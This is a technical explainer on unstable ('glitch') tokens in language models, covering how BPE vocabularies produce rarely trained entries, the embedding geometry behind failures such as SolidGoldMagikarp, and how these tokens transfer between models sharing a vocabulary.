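# Unstable tokens in language models: their causes and their transfer between models

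## How text becomes tokens, and when a token counts as unstable

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, characters or bytes. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. An unstable token is a vocabulary entry on which a model behaves abnormally. When a user asks the model to repeat the token, it writes something else, refuses, or rambles.

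Text that contains an unstable token usually looks harmless. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome" and "fort awesome", which differ by one space. "fortawesome" is a single entry in the vocabulary, while "fort awesome" reaches the model as several ordinary tokens. A model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

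Most authors call such entries glitch tokens. The best known is SolidGoldMagikarp, which is in the vocabulary of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Several later models reused that vocabulary. The problem persists in newer models, and Tang and colleagues cite reports of it in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

Most current tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The algorithm starts with single characters. It counts all neighbouring pairs in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, records this as a merge rule, and repeats.

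Their demonstration corpus has four distinct words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. With a dot to mark the end of each word, the starting vocabulary has 11 symbols. The letter e is followed by s nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs, s followed by t and t followed by the dot, also occur nine times. The next most frequent pair, w followed by e, occurs eight times. The program breaks ties by choosing the pair that appeared first.

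| Merge | Pair joined | Count | "newest" is now | "widest" is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · | w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · | w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· | w i d est· |

The vocabulary now has 14 entries. The tokenizer processes a new text by splitting it into characters and applying the merge rules in the order it learned them, until none applies. The word "lowest", which is not in the corpus, becomes l, o, w, est·.

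Two of the three new entries no longer appear in the tokenized corpus. Every "es" has been merged into "est", and every "est" into "est·", but BPE keeps both in the vocabulary. If a user types "does", the tokenizer produces d, o, es and the dot. A model trained only on the four-word corpus, tokenized with these merges, would never have seen the token "es" before.

Real vocabularies are much larger; Llama 3's has 128,256 entries. Most tokenizers now start from the 256 possible byte values, which lets them represent any character in any script. UTF-8, the usual way to store text, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Chinese character. A token can also include a leading space, so the same word may have separate entries with and without the space.

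### From token numbers to vectors and back

A token number is only a row index. The model keeps a table with one learned vector per vocabulary entry, the input embeddings, and replaces each number with the vector in that row. The layers of the network turn the resulting sequence into a hidden state h, the vector from which the model makes its prediction. The output embeddings, again one vector v(k) for every token k, then supply the scores. The model multiplies h and v(k) component by component and adds up the products:

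logit(k) = h · v(k)

The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, with a sum over the whole vocabulary in the denominator:

p(k) = exp(logit(k)) / Σ exp(logit(j))

If the hidden state h is (2, 1) and three tokens have the output embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), their logits are 2, 1 and −3, and their probabilities are 72.7, 26.8 and 0.5 percent. The last token's embedding points away from the hidden state, so the model will hardly ever write that token there. To repeat a token, a model has to recognise it through its input embedding and then give it a high logit through its output embedding, and either step can fail.

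A rare token's input embedding is updated much less often than its output embedding. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, derived the update rules for the recurrent networks of the time. An input embedding changes only when its token appears in the input, while every output embedding changes at every step. The output embedding of the correct next token moves towards the hidden state, and each of the others moves away from the hidden state in proportion to the probability the model gave its token.

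A token that never occurs in training is never the correct prediction. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, whose detection software several later studies use, Land and Bartolo (2024) describe how this affects current models. Training pushes the output embeddings of absent tokens in similar ways, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. The input embeddings of these tokens keep their starting values, or shrink towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, which makes weights slightly smaller at every step.

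Some models use a single table for both jobs, which is called tying the embeddings. This saves a lot of space in small models. In Pythia 70M, a small research model with two tables, the embeddings make up over 73 percent of all parameters, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists GPT-2 and Gemma as tied, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. Alibaba's Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion.

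The shared table mostly resembles an output table. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied version of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, after fitting a linear map between the tables. The tied vectors had a mean cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.72 with the untied output embeddings and 0.53 with the untied input embeddings. The two versions were trained on different editions of the corpus, so tying may not account for the whole gap, but increasing the updates from the input side during training reduced the bias toward the output table. In a tied model, the input vector of a token absent from the training data is shaped only by training that treats the token as a wrong answer.

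### Why a vocabulary contains entries that the model hardly meets

Developers train the tokenizer first, freeze it, and then train the model on the token numbers it produces. Strings that appear often in the tokenizer's training text get their own tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of the misspelling "teh", which a tokenizer trained on web pages is more likely to store as one token than a tokenizer trained on edited prose. If the tokenizer stores "teh" as one token but the model is trained on edited prose, the model has few examples to learn that token from.

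The mismatch between a tokenizer's training data and the model's is largest when developers reuse an existing tokenizer. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's, which OpenAI trained on a collection of web pages called WebText, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). The same paper lists the tokenizers of LLaMA, Gemini and DeepSeek as trained on those models' own data, which should reduce the mismatch.

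It does not remove the problem, because a tokenizer usually learns from a smaller sample, where one odd document can strongly affect which tokens it learns. StarCoder2, an open model for program code, has a long token made from the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" with a typo in it. Land and Bartolo traced it to a single document that showed how long a Java variable name can be. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) reproduced the effect with its own tokenizers. The first 5,000 merges of one tokenizer included "FHIR" and several longer tokens built on it, all from one PHP project. Another made 32,508 merges on Java code, but only 19,585 of its tokens occurred in a test set of newer repositories.

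### Rare in training, unusual in its vectors, or aberrant in behaviour

Researchers define "glitch token" in different ways. Land and Bartolo use the term for vocabulary entries that are nearly or entirely absent from the model's training, which is a suspected cause of the problem. Tang and colleagues use it for entries that make a model's output inconsistent with its input, which is a symptom. Many studies use neither criterion directly and rely instead on whether the token's embeddings look unusual. It is safer to ask separately whether a token is rare in training, whether its vectors are unusual, and whether the model misbehaves on it.

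Confirming that a token is rare requires counts from the training data, which developers seldom publish. Such counts are available for OLMo v1.7, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so Land and Bartolo could compare its tokens' training counts, vectors and behaviour. The counts and vectors agreed well, from tokens that hardly appeared in training to the most common ones. Behaviour matched them less closely. Land and Bartolo tested it with prompts that push a model to repeat a token, and counted a failure when the model never gave the token a probability of at least 1 percent. Of the 993 tokens with the most suspicious vectors, 175 failed. When they ran the test on all 49,575 tokens, they found 191 failures, so the search by vectors had missed 16.

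Unusual vectors can also have another cause. In *BPE Gets Picky*, Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024) measured embedding lengths in small translation models and found short vectors among both the rarest and the most frequent tokens. They suspected that very common tokens occur in so many contexts that their vectors become unspecific.

A token does not have to be rare to cause misbehaviour. Jamba, a model from AI21, has a start-of-text marker that clearly occurred in its training, yet the model gives it a probability of about one in a hundred million when a prompt calls for it. Such markers appear only as input, and Land and Bartolo count them among the cases where their repetition test is misleading.

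*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a better example. The researchers discarded the half of each vocabulary whose vectors looked less trained, then built unusual pairs from the remaining tokens that contain an incomplete character. Llama 3.1 could not repeat 48 of 100 such pairs under any of four prompts, but it repeated all 100 pairs of whole-character tokens with similar vectors. The researchers judged training by the vectors and had no counts of how often each token appeared in the training data. Some rare tokens may therefore have been included, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

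Whether a token counts as unstable depends just as much on the test. Land and Bartolo tested the 2,540 most suspicious tokens in Llama 3 8B and confirmed 556 as under-trained. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 glitch tokens, because they tested the whole vocabulary and included every token that the model failed to repeat, spell or count the characters of.

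Other terms describe where an entry comes from or how often it appears in the model's training data. An under-trained token appears there very rarely, and an untrained token never does. The byte values F5 to FF, which UTF-8 never uses, are typical untrained tokens in vocabularies that include them.

A fragment token is a vocabulary entry that BPE created as a step toward a longer one and that seldom occurs alone, like "es" in the toy corpus or "entucky" once BPE has built "Kentucky". Fragments can be very rare. *MinGram* (2026), a paper on an alternative to BPE, reports that "impse" (from "glimpse") occurs 6 times and "practition" 24 times in a corpus where a token with a frequency of one in ten million would occur 718 times.

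An incomplete token holds only some of a character's bytes, so it is not valid text on its own. For example, one vocabulary that Jang and colleagues examined has an entry for the bytes E0 A4, the first two of the three bytes in the Devanagari letter ट.

An unreachable token is a vocabulary entry that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tokenizer that splits "information" into "inform" and "ation". If a developer adds "infor" and "mation" to the vocabulary, the older merge rules still produce the old split, and the new entries go unused. To check a token, a developer runs its text through the tokenizer and sees whether the same single token comes back. In four tokenizers that the researchers extended in the usual way, between 3.6 and 10.5 percent of the added entries failed this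 check. The check covers only merge rules. Llama 3's tokenizer can also look up a whole chunk of text directly, and it reaches some entries that way.

These labels overlap. A fragment is often under-trained as well, while an incomplete token may be common in training and still fail when it appears next to unusual tokens.

### What it means for instability to transfer

Instability transfers when a token number, string or mechanism that is unstable in one model is also unstable in another under the same test.

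Comparing token numbers between two models makes sense only if they have the same vocabulary, or if one vocabulary extends the other and keeps its numbering. Otherwise, the same number stands for unrelated text.

Users can type the same string into any two models, but the second model's tokenizer may split it into harmless pieces. Land and Bartolo used the published tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick out likely fragments, and Claude 2.1 failed on some of them. None of them affected the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer. If a string causes failures under two quite different tokenizations, a single bad vocabulary entry is unlikely to be the cause.

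The same mechanism can cause failures in different models even when the models share none of the failing strings. Jang and colleagues built a separate set of unusual token pairs for each of five models, all with different vocabularies. In every model, these pairs failed more often than pairs of complete tokens.

The kind of transfer to expect depends on what the two models share. If they share a vocabulary, the same tokens could fail in both. Shared training data makes the same tokens rare in both, provided the tokenizer splits the data in the same way. A model that starts from another's finished weights inherits its embeddings, including any faulty ones, and keeps them until further training changes them. Post-training, the later rounds of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, can change how a model responds to a token that it still processes poorly.

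The cases that follow vary these factors. GPT-2 and GPT-J share a vocabulary but were trained on different data, and the same is true of Pythia and OLMo. Vicuna started from Llama's weights and received its own post-training. With closed models such as OpenAI's, outsiders can inspect the vocabulary but not the weights or how often each token appeared in training, so behaviour is the only direct evidence.

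## SolidGoldMagikarp in the models that use GPT-2's vocabulary

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. OpenAI kept it for GPT-3, and two open models from other developers, GPT-J (2021) and Microsoft's Phi-2 (2023), also use it. These models share token numbers but have different training data, so they are a natural first test of whether unstable tokens transfer between models. Researchers also first noticed unstable tokens in this family.

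### How Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across the tokens while building a method that searches for prompts that make a language model produce a chosen completion. The search works only if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. To check this in GPT-2 and GPT-J, they used k-means clustering to group the embeddings around a set of centres.

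For each centre they looked up the nearest real token, expecting a typical member of the group. Over many runs they kept getting the same odd strings, such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", which often did not belong to the group. Many of these tokens were the ones closest to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 vectors. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centroid, while the average token is 1.003 away. They had first suspected, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors.

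Web searches explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute". The leading space matters because without it the tokenizer splits the name into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp" instead of producing a single token.

They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to repeat each token in the vocabulary. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so the model should always pick the highest-scoring next token. Automatic matching ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. They asked ChatGPT to repeat the rest in lists of 50, which left 374. They called 241 of these "merely confused" and the other 133 "truly weird". The merely confused tokens were mostly word fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

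The list is a poor basis for measuring transfer between davinci-instruct-beta and ChatGPT because it includes only tokens that caused trouble in both. The boundary between the two groups was also a matter of judgement, as Rumbelow and Watkins acknowledged.

### What the GPT-3 models wrote instead

Davinci-instruct-beta failed in more varied ways than ChatGPT, which usually stalled after the opening quotation mark. These are some of its answers to requests to repeat a token:

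| Kind of failure | Token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Another word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another unstable token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Invented spelling | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Ominous remark | " externalTo" | "They're not going to be happy about this." |

It also produced many evasions, such as "I can't hear you." In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) estimated that about 15 percent of several thousand completions contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" that the models repeat without difficulty. The researchers could not explain why it appeared in the completions.

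At temperature 0 the same prompt should always give the same answer, but with many of these tokens it did not. Asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", the model answered "You are not a robot." about as often as "You are a banana." Rumbelow and Watkins guessed, but did not test, that the token leaves several continuations with almost equal scores, so that tiny rounding errors decide which one comes first. Only two tokens gave consistent results under all twelve wordings of the prompt: " Dragonbound" always produced "Deity", and "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" produced a shortened version of itself.

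This behaviour is now historical, and ChatGPT's answers were already changing during the investigation. Asked to repeat " Smartstocks", it first answered "Followers", then "406" a couple of weeks later, and then stalled. By 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although davinci-instruct-beta still behaved anomalously. Rumbelow and Watkins expected GPT-4 to keep the old vocabulary, but OpenAI gave it a new one, cl100k_base. *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) found anomalous tokens in that vocabulary too.

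### Where the strings came from

SolidGoldMagikarp is the username of a Reddit user who posted in r/counting, a forum where people count upwards one post at a time. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several other tokens to the forum's "Hall of Counters", a chart of its most prolific members, including " Adinida", " Smartstocks" and " davidjl", which is the name davidjl123 without its digits. A reader of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found a single page that listed five of the names together, along with other usernames that caused similar behaviour. A few very active users can make a name appear often enough for BPE to make it a single token.

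Other strings come from games and web software. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* counted how many of the 20,610 files in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, contained each token. " UCHIJ" occurs in five files, always inside a longer string from Minecraft crash logs. "catentry", from an inventory format, occurs in four. "cffff", a colour code in World of Warcraft chat logs, occurs in 156. "EStreamFrame" comes from a code library for the game store Steam and occurs in none.

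The same catalogue explains the tokens made of the repeated characters "ÃÂ", which appear when software decodes text wrongly. GPT-2's vocabulary has entries for runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 of these pairs. The long runs came from old comments on one website. OpenAI's vocabularies for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain none of these entries.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokenizer was trained on raw web text and the models on a cleaner selection, in which counting threads and shop back-ends hardly appear. This fits the low counts in OpenWebText, where most of the documented glitch tokens are rare. But OpenAI has not released the original data, so any explanation of how the tokenizer's training data came to include so much text that GPT-2's did not is still a guess.

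The token ".[" is on the list of weird tokens even though it occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly in front of reference numbers. The catalogue suggests that GPT-2 learns to ignore a token that does not help predict the text after it, which would make even a common token unstable. The catalogue does not test this directly, and the file count is only a rough guide to what GPT-2 saw because the corpus is a recreation.

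### Why a token in the middle can never win

The tokens' position near the centroid suggested a geometric explanation for why models could not output them. The explanation depends on the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points. In two dimensions, this is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points.

Suppose the output embedding of a glitch token g lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' output embeddings. Then v(g) is a weighted average of them, with weights a(i) that are never negative and add up to 1:

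v(g) = Σ a(i) v(i)

Multiplying both sides by the hidden state h turns each vector into its token's score:

logit(g) = Σ a(i) logit(i)

So the score of g is the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If v(g) is strictly inside the hull, the score of g is strictly below the largest of the others, unless h = 0, in which case every token scores zero. To see this, shift v(g) by εh, with ε > 0 small enough that it stays in the hull. The shift raises the score by ε|h|², and the raised score still cannot exceed the largest of the others, so the original score must have been below it.

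Three corner tokens, A, B and C, and a token G in the middle are enough to show this:

```
                A (1, 5)
                   /\
                  /  \
                 /    \
                /      \
               /        \
              /  G (1,1) \
             /            \
            /______________\
     B (-2, -1)         C (4, -1)
```

G is the average of the three corners, so each weight is one third.

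| Hidden state h | A | B | C | G | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 | A |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | 4 | 1 | C |
| (−1, −1) | −6 | 3 | −3 | −2 | B |
| (1, 1) | 6 | −3 | 3 | 2 | A |

In the last row, the hidden state points in the same direction as G's embedding, but A still gets the highest score. A model with these embeddings could never output G at temperature 0, though it could sample G by chance at a higher temperature.

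The proof requires that the model adds no bias (a fixed number for each token) to the scores. If G had a bias of 5, it would score 6 in the first row and beat A. The proof concerns only output embeddings. GPT-2 has no output bias, and it ties its input and output embeddings, so the vectors that researchers found near the centre also produce the scores. GPT-J has an output bias and separate input and output tables, so a token near the centre of its input table may be anywhere in its output table. Even if the token were inside the hull there, the bias could give it the highest score.

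### How many glitch tokens lie inside

A February 2023 test scored every token in the vocabulary against many random directions, treating each direction as a hidden state, and recorded which token scored highest each time. 85 of the 133 "truly weird" tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", were among the 510 tokens that never scored highest. In a control run that replaced the real embeddings with 50,257 random vectors, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

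The figure of 85 is an upper limit on the number of these tokens strictly inside the hull. A token that wins at least once cannot be strictly inside, so the argument does not apply to the other 48. A token that never wins may be inside, or it may be a corner that wins only in a narrow range of directions that the random sample missed. The control does not settle this, because real embeddings differ much more in length and position than random ones. Linear programming could decide each case exactly by checking whether the weights a(i) exist. The person who ran the test described the result only as some evidence that the tokens were interior points.

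GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, is a clear counterexample, because Rumbelow and Watkins found its anomalous tokens farthest from the centroid. The farthest is "rawdownload", at a distance of 3.34, compared with an average of 1.84. The point farthest from a centre is always a corner of the convex hull, so a hidden state pointing from the centroid towards "rawdownload" would give that token the highest score. Even in GPT-2 Small, where many glitch tokens are near the centroid, "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity" are among the farthest from it.

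The 20 farthest tokens in GPT-2 XL lie between 3.32 and 3.34 from the centroid. This narrow band is consistent with Land and Bartolo's account of output embeddings, which implies that training pushes the vectors of absent tokens in the same direction. Rumbelow and Watkins also suggested that the vectors had stayed close to their random starting values, and that differences in those values could explain why the tokens end up near the centre in one model and far from it in another.

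They also measured how often three models could repeat the anomalous tokens. They showed each model three examples of a string followed by the same string, and then gave it a new string to copy:

| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
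| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-2 XL did best on its anomalous tokens, which are far from the centre, even though GPT-J is much larger. Rumbelow and Watkins hypothesised from these results that a central position makes a token hard to repeat, but left this for later study. These models also differ in size, training data and whether they tie their embeddings, so three results are not enough to show that position is the cause.

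A token on the outside of the hull can still be almost impossible for a model to output. A simple way to output token g is to produce a hidden state that points along its vector, v(g). But if v(g) has a larger dot product with another token's vector than with itself, that other token scores higher. GPT-2 contains such tokens. This could explain why a model keeps giving the same wrong word. The condition is much weaker than being inside the hull, because it concerns only the direction of v(g).

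### What the geometry leaves out

The convex hull explains only why a model fails to write a token, not why the token's presence in a prompt leads to insults or talk of deities. Even if it cannot write the token, a model that interpreted the request correctly could still write "SolidGoldMagikarp" in smaller tokens, letter by letter if necessary.

There is good evidence that the models also misread some tokens. A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins asked text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, to list words associated with each glitch token, which does not require the model to write the token itself. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" the list began with "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide", so the model was treating the username as a word for distributing things. For " attRot", a variable name from the game Kerbal Space Program, the model listed words related to deities and mythology.

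For " gmaxwell", by contrast, the model listed "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin", which fits the real person behind the username. The model had learned what the token refers to, yet the token is listed among those GPT-3 could not properly repeat. The model therefore seems to fail mainly when it outputs " gmaxwell", whereas with " SolidGoldMagikarp" it already goes wrong when it reads the token. However, the association prompts and the repetition tests used different GPT-3 models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

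### Which tokens fail in GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2

Land and Bartolo applied their vector search and repetition prompts to four models with this vocabulary:

| Model | Parameters | Embeddings | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.4 billion | tied | 49 | 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | tied | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | separate | 200 | 999 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | separate | 103 | 999 |

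Some tokens fail in models that different developers trained on different data. " externalToEVA" is a confirmed case in both GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, and " TheNitrome", a fragment of " TheNitromeFan", is one in both GPT-2 and Phi-2. If a string is rare in most collections of text, its token will be under-trained in most models that have one for it.

Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as an unstable token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, the model for which OpenAI built the vocabulary. Their explanation is that the training data of GPT-J and Phi-2 differs more from the text used to build the tokenizer than GPT-2's does. The username probably appeared often enough in GPT-2's training data for the model to handle it, but not in the later models' data. This would also explain why they confirmed more unstable tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 than in GPT-2.

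The models differ in more than their training data. GPT-J and Phi-2 have separate input and output embedding tables, so Land and Bartolo had to pick candidates by the length of the input embeddings. For GPT-2, which uses one table for both, they used the direction of the embeddings. GPT-J also has 143 dummy entries that pad its vocabulary to 50,400, and Land and Bartolo note that unused special tokens can raise a model's count. These differences make the exact ratio of 200 to 67 hard to interpret. They matter less for " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is an ordinary entry with the same token ID in every model.

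GPT-2 also has unstable tokens that have nothing to do with usernames. Land and Bartolo found that almost all the ASCII control characters, invisible codes from the early days of computing, appear untrained. These include even the tab and the carriage return, which are common in ordinary files. They suspect that OpenAI removed these characters when it cleaned the training text, while a user's input can still contain them.

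### Wrong answers as a mark of a model's origin

Two models can fail on the same token but give different wrong answers. davinci-instruct-beta often produced the word " newcom", but GPT-2 and GPT-J did not when Rumbelow and Watkins gave them the same tokens. Among OpenAI's later models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", and text-davinci-002 turned it into "disperse". All three started from the same base model, code-davinci-002, but received different post-training.

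A comparison of next-token probabilities in February 2023 showed where the two words came from. The prompt asked for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and then began the answer with "The word is". These are the probabilities, in percent, of the two possible openings:

| Model | "dis" (as in "disperse") | "dist" (as in "distribute") |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 32.04 | 32.74 |
| text-davinci-002 | 99.99 | 0.0000004 |
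| text-davinci-003 | 0.15 | 99.84 |
| davinci, an older base model | 0.04 | 0.003 |

The base model already favoured two wrong answers, "distribute" and "disperse", about equally. Post-training left the fault in place and made each later model give one of the two, so someone who saw only the later models' answers might have thought that the models had unrelated faults.

The same method linked some smaller models to their bases. Text-curie-001 began its answer with "Go" in 11.9 percent of cases. Its base model, curie, gave this opening a probability of 2.8 percent, while four other base models each gave it less than 0.01 percent. The link between text-ada-001 and ada was much weaker, at 0.30 percent against 0.20 percent for the next candidate. Two instruct models, text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, matched none of the five base models. The published results cover only one token, with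 prompts that varied between models and without an estimate of how often unrelated models would match by chance.

The experimenter hypothesized that an under-trained token keeps a vector close to its random starting one, which happens to lie near some concept the model has learned. If so, two models trained from different starting values would give different wrong answers even if they had learned from the same text. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) provides some indirect support. It reports that models trained on exactly the same data can still be told apart by their outputs, though it did not study glitch tokens.

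A developer can also create such a mark on purpose. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues fine-tune a model to give a predetermined output when it receives certain under-trained tokens. The owner can later send those tokens to a suspected copy and check for that output, without access to the copy's weights.

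## GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo: one vocabulary, different training data

GPT-NeoX's vocabulary allows a cleaner comparison than GPT-2's because the text used to build its tokenizer is public. The research group EleutherAI built the tokenizer on The Pile, an open collection of text, and then trained the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX model on the same collection. EleutherAI's Pythia models also use this tokenizer and The Pile. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) adopted the tokenizer for its OLMo models but trained them on other text. Version 1.7 used the Dolma 1.7 collection, according to Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024).

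Land and Bartolo tested the 993 most suspicious tokens in each model:

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Confirmed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | The Pile | 10 | "FFIRMED", " taxp", " affidav" |
| Pythia | 6.7 billion | The Pile | 14 | "FFIRMED", " taxp", " affidav" |
| OLMo v1.7 | 7 billion | Dolma 1.7 | 178 | "FFIRMED", "medscimonit" |

OLMo has almost 13 times as many confirmed tokens as Pythia, although the two models are nearly the same size. Training data is the obvious explanation, but the developers also applied weight decay differently. Weight decay changes the vectors that Land and Bartolo used to pick candidates, so the counts may not be comparable.

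### Why unused output embeddings drift together

The common direction of unused output embeddings comes from the way training updates them. After each prediction, plain gradient descent changes the output embedding v(k) of every token k by

change in v(k) = η · (y(k) − p(k)) · h

As before, h is the hidden state and p(k) is the token's probability. The learning rate η sets the step size. The value of y(k) is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 72.7, 26.8 and 0.5 percent, and the first token is correct. Its embedding moves by 0.273 ηh, towards the hidden state. The embeddings of the other two move by −0.268 ηh and −0.005 ηh, away from it.

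For a token that never occurs in training, y(k) is always 0, so every step pushes its embedding away from the current hidden state. The hidden states are the same for all absent tokens, and whatever those states have in common adds up over many steps, which gives the absent tokens their shared direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that this is useful to the model because absent tokens always get very low scores if every hidden state contains a constant component and their embeddings point against it.

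Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) pointed out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that this account is incomplete. The three changes in the example add up to zero, as they do at every step, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore cannot move the average of all the embeddings, yet in trained models that average lies well away from the origin. They attribute this to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their updates, and the changes no longer cancel.

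To test this, they trained pairs of GPT-2-style models that differed only in how the optimizer treated the embeddings. Their variant, Coupled Adam, uses the same update scale for every token. In models with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the length of the average embedding vector from 82 percent of a typical embedding's length to 3 percent. The effect also appeared at 355 and 760 million parameters. These figures cover the whole vocabulary, so they do not measure how far absent tokens drift. But absent tokens should have very small gradients, so Adam probably accounts for much of their drift too. If so, a search based on the common direction might work less well on a model trained with Coupled Adam.

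### Measuring the distance from known unused tokens

To find the common direction, Land and Bartolo start with tokens that they already know to be unused. These can be placeholder entries that developers reserve for later, or rows that pad the table beyond the end of the vocabulary. They average the output embeddings of these n tokens into a reference vector u:

u = (1/n) Σ v(i)

They then calculate the cosine distance between this reference and every other token k:

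distance(k) = 1 − (v(k) · u) / (|v(k)| |u|)

A distance of 0 means the token points in the same direction as the reference vector, and a distance of 1 means it is at a right angle to it. If two known unused tokens have the output embeddings (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the reference vector is (1, 0). A token at (0.9, 0.1) has a length of 0.9055, so its distance is 1 − 0.9/0.9055, or about 0.006, which makes it highly suspicious. A token at (0.2, 0.98) has a distance of about 0.80 and looks well trained. The length of a token's vector does not affect the distance, so a token at (0.09, 0.01) would be just as suspicious as the one at (0.9, 0.1).

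The measure becomes less useful if all the vectors in a table point in nearly the same direction, which Land and Bartolo noticed in Google's Gemma models. They tried subtracting the average embedding from every vector and, separately, removing the strongest shared direction, but neither correction helped consistently. In Gemma 2B, the plain distance led to 3,161 confirmed tokens, subtracting the average led to 3,310, and removing the shared direction led to 2,889. In GPT-2 Medium, all three versions led to 49.

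GPT-NeoX, Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models have separate input and output embedding tables, so Land and Bartolo rank these models' tokens by the length of the input embedding instead. This method requires no list of known unused tokens.

### Why unused input embeddings shrink

In a separate input table, only weight decay can change the row of a token that never appears in the input. In OLMo's standard version of the rule, every step multiplies each parameter by 1 minus 0.1 times the learning rate, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains. The learning rate of the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo peaked at 0.0003, according to *OLMo* (2024). At that rate, a row under this rule would lose 0.00003 of its length at each step:

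length after T steps = starting length × (1 − 0.00003)^T

If a row shrinks at a constant rate of 0.00003 per step, about 5 percent of its length is left after 100,000 steps and less than a millionth after 477,000. The last stage of OLMo 1.7's training started from a checkpoint at step 477,000, according to Ai2's training configuration *OLMo 1.7 7B anneal*. Real rows shrink more slowly because the learning rate falls during training.

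Land and Bartolo knew of no systematic experiments on weight decay and rare tokens in recent language models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) have since run a small one, reported in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. They trained four tiny models with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 500 of which never appeared in the training text. The models differed in whether the input and output tables were tied and whether weight decay applied to the embeddings. With separate tables and weight decay, the input embeddings of all 500 tokens shrank to about 41 percent of their starting length after 3,000 steps, matching the formula to five significant digits. Their output embeddings stayed a normal size. With tied tables, or without weight decay on the embeddings, no input embedding shrank in this way.

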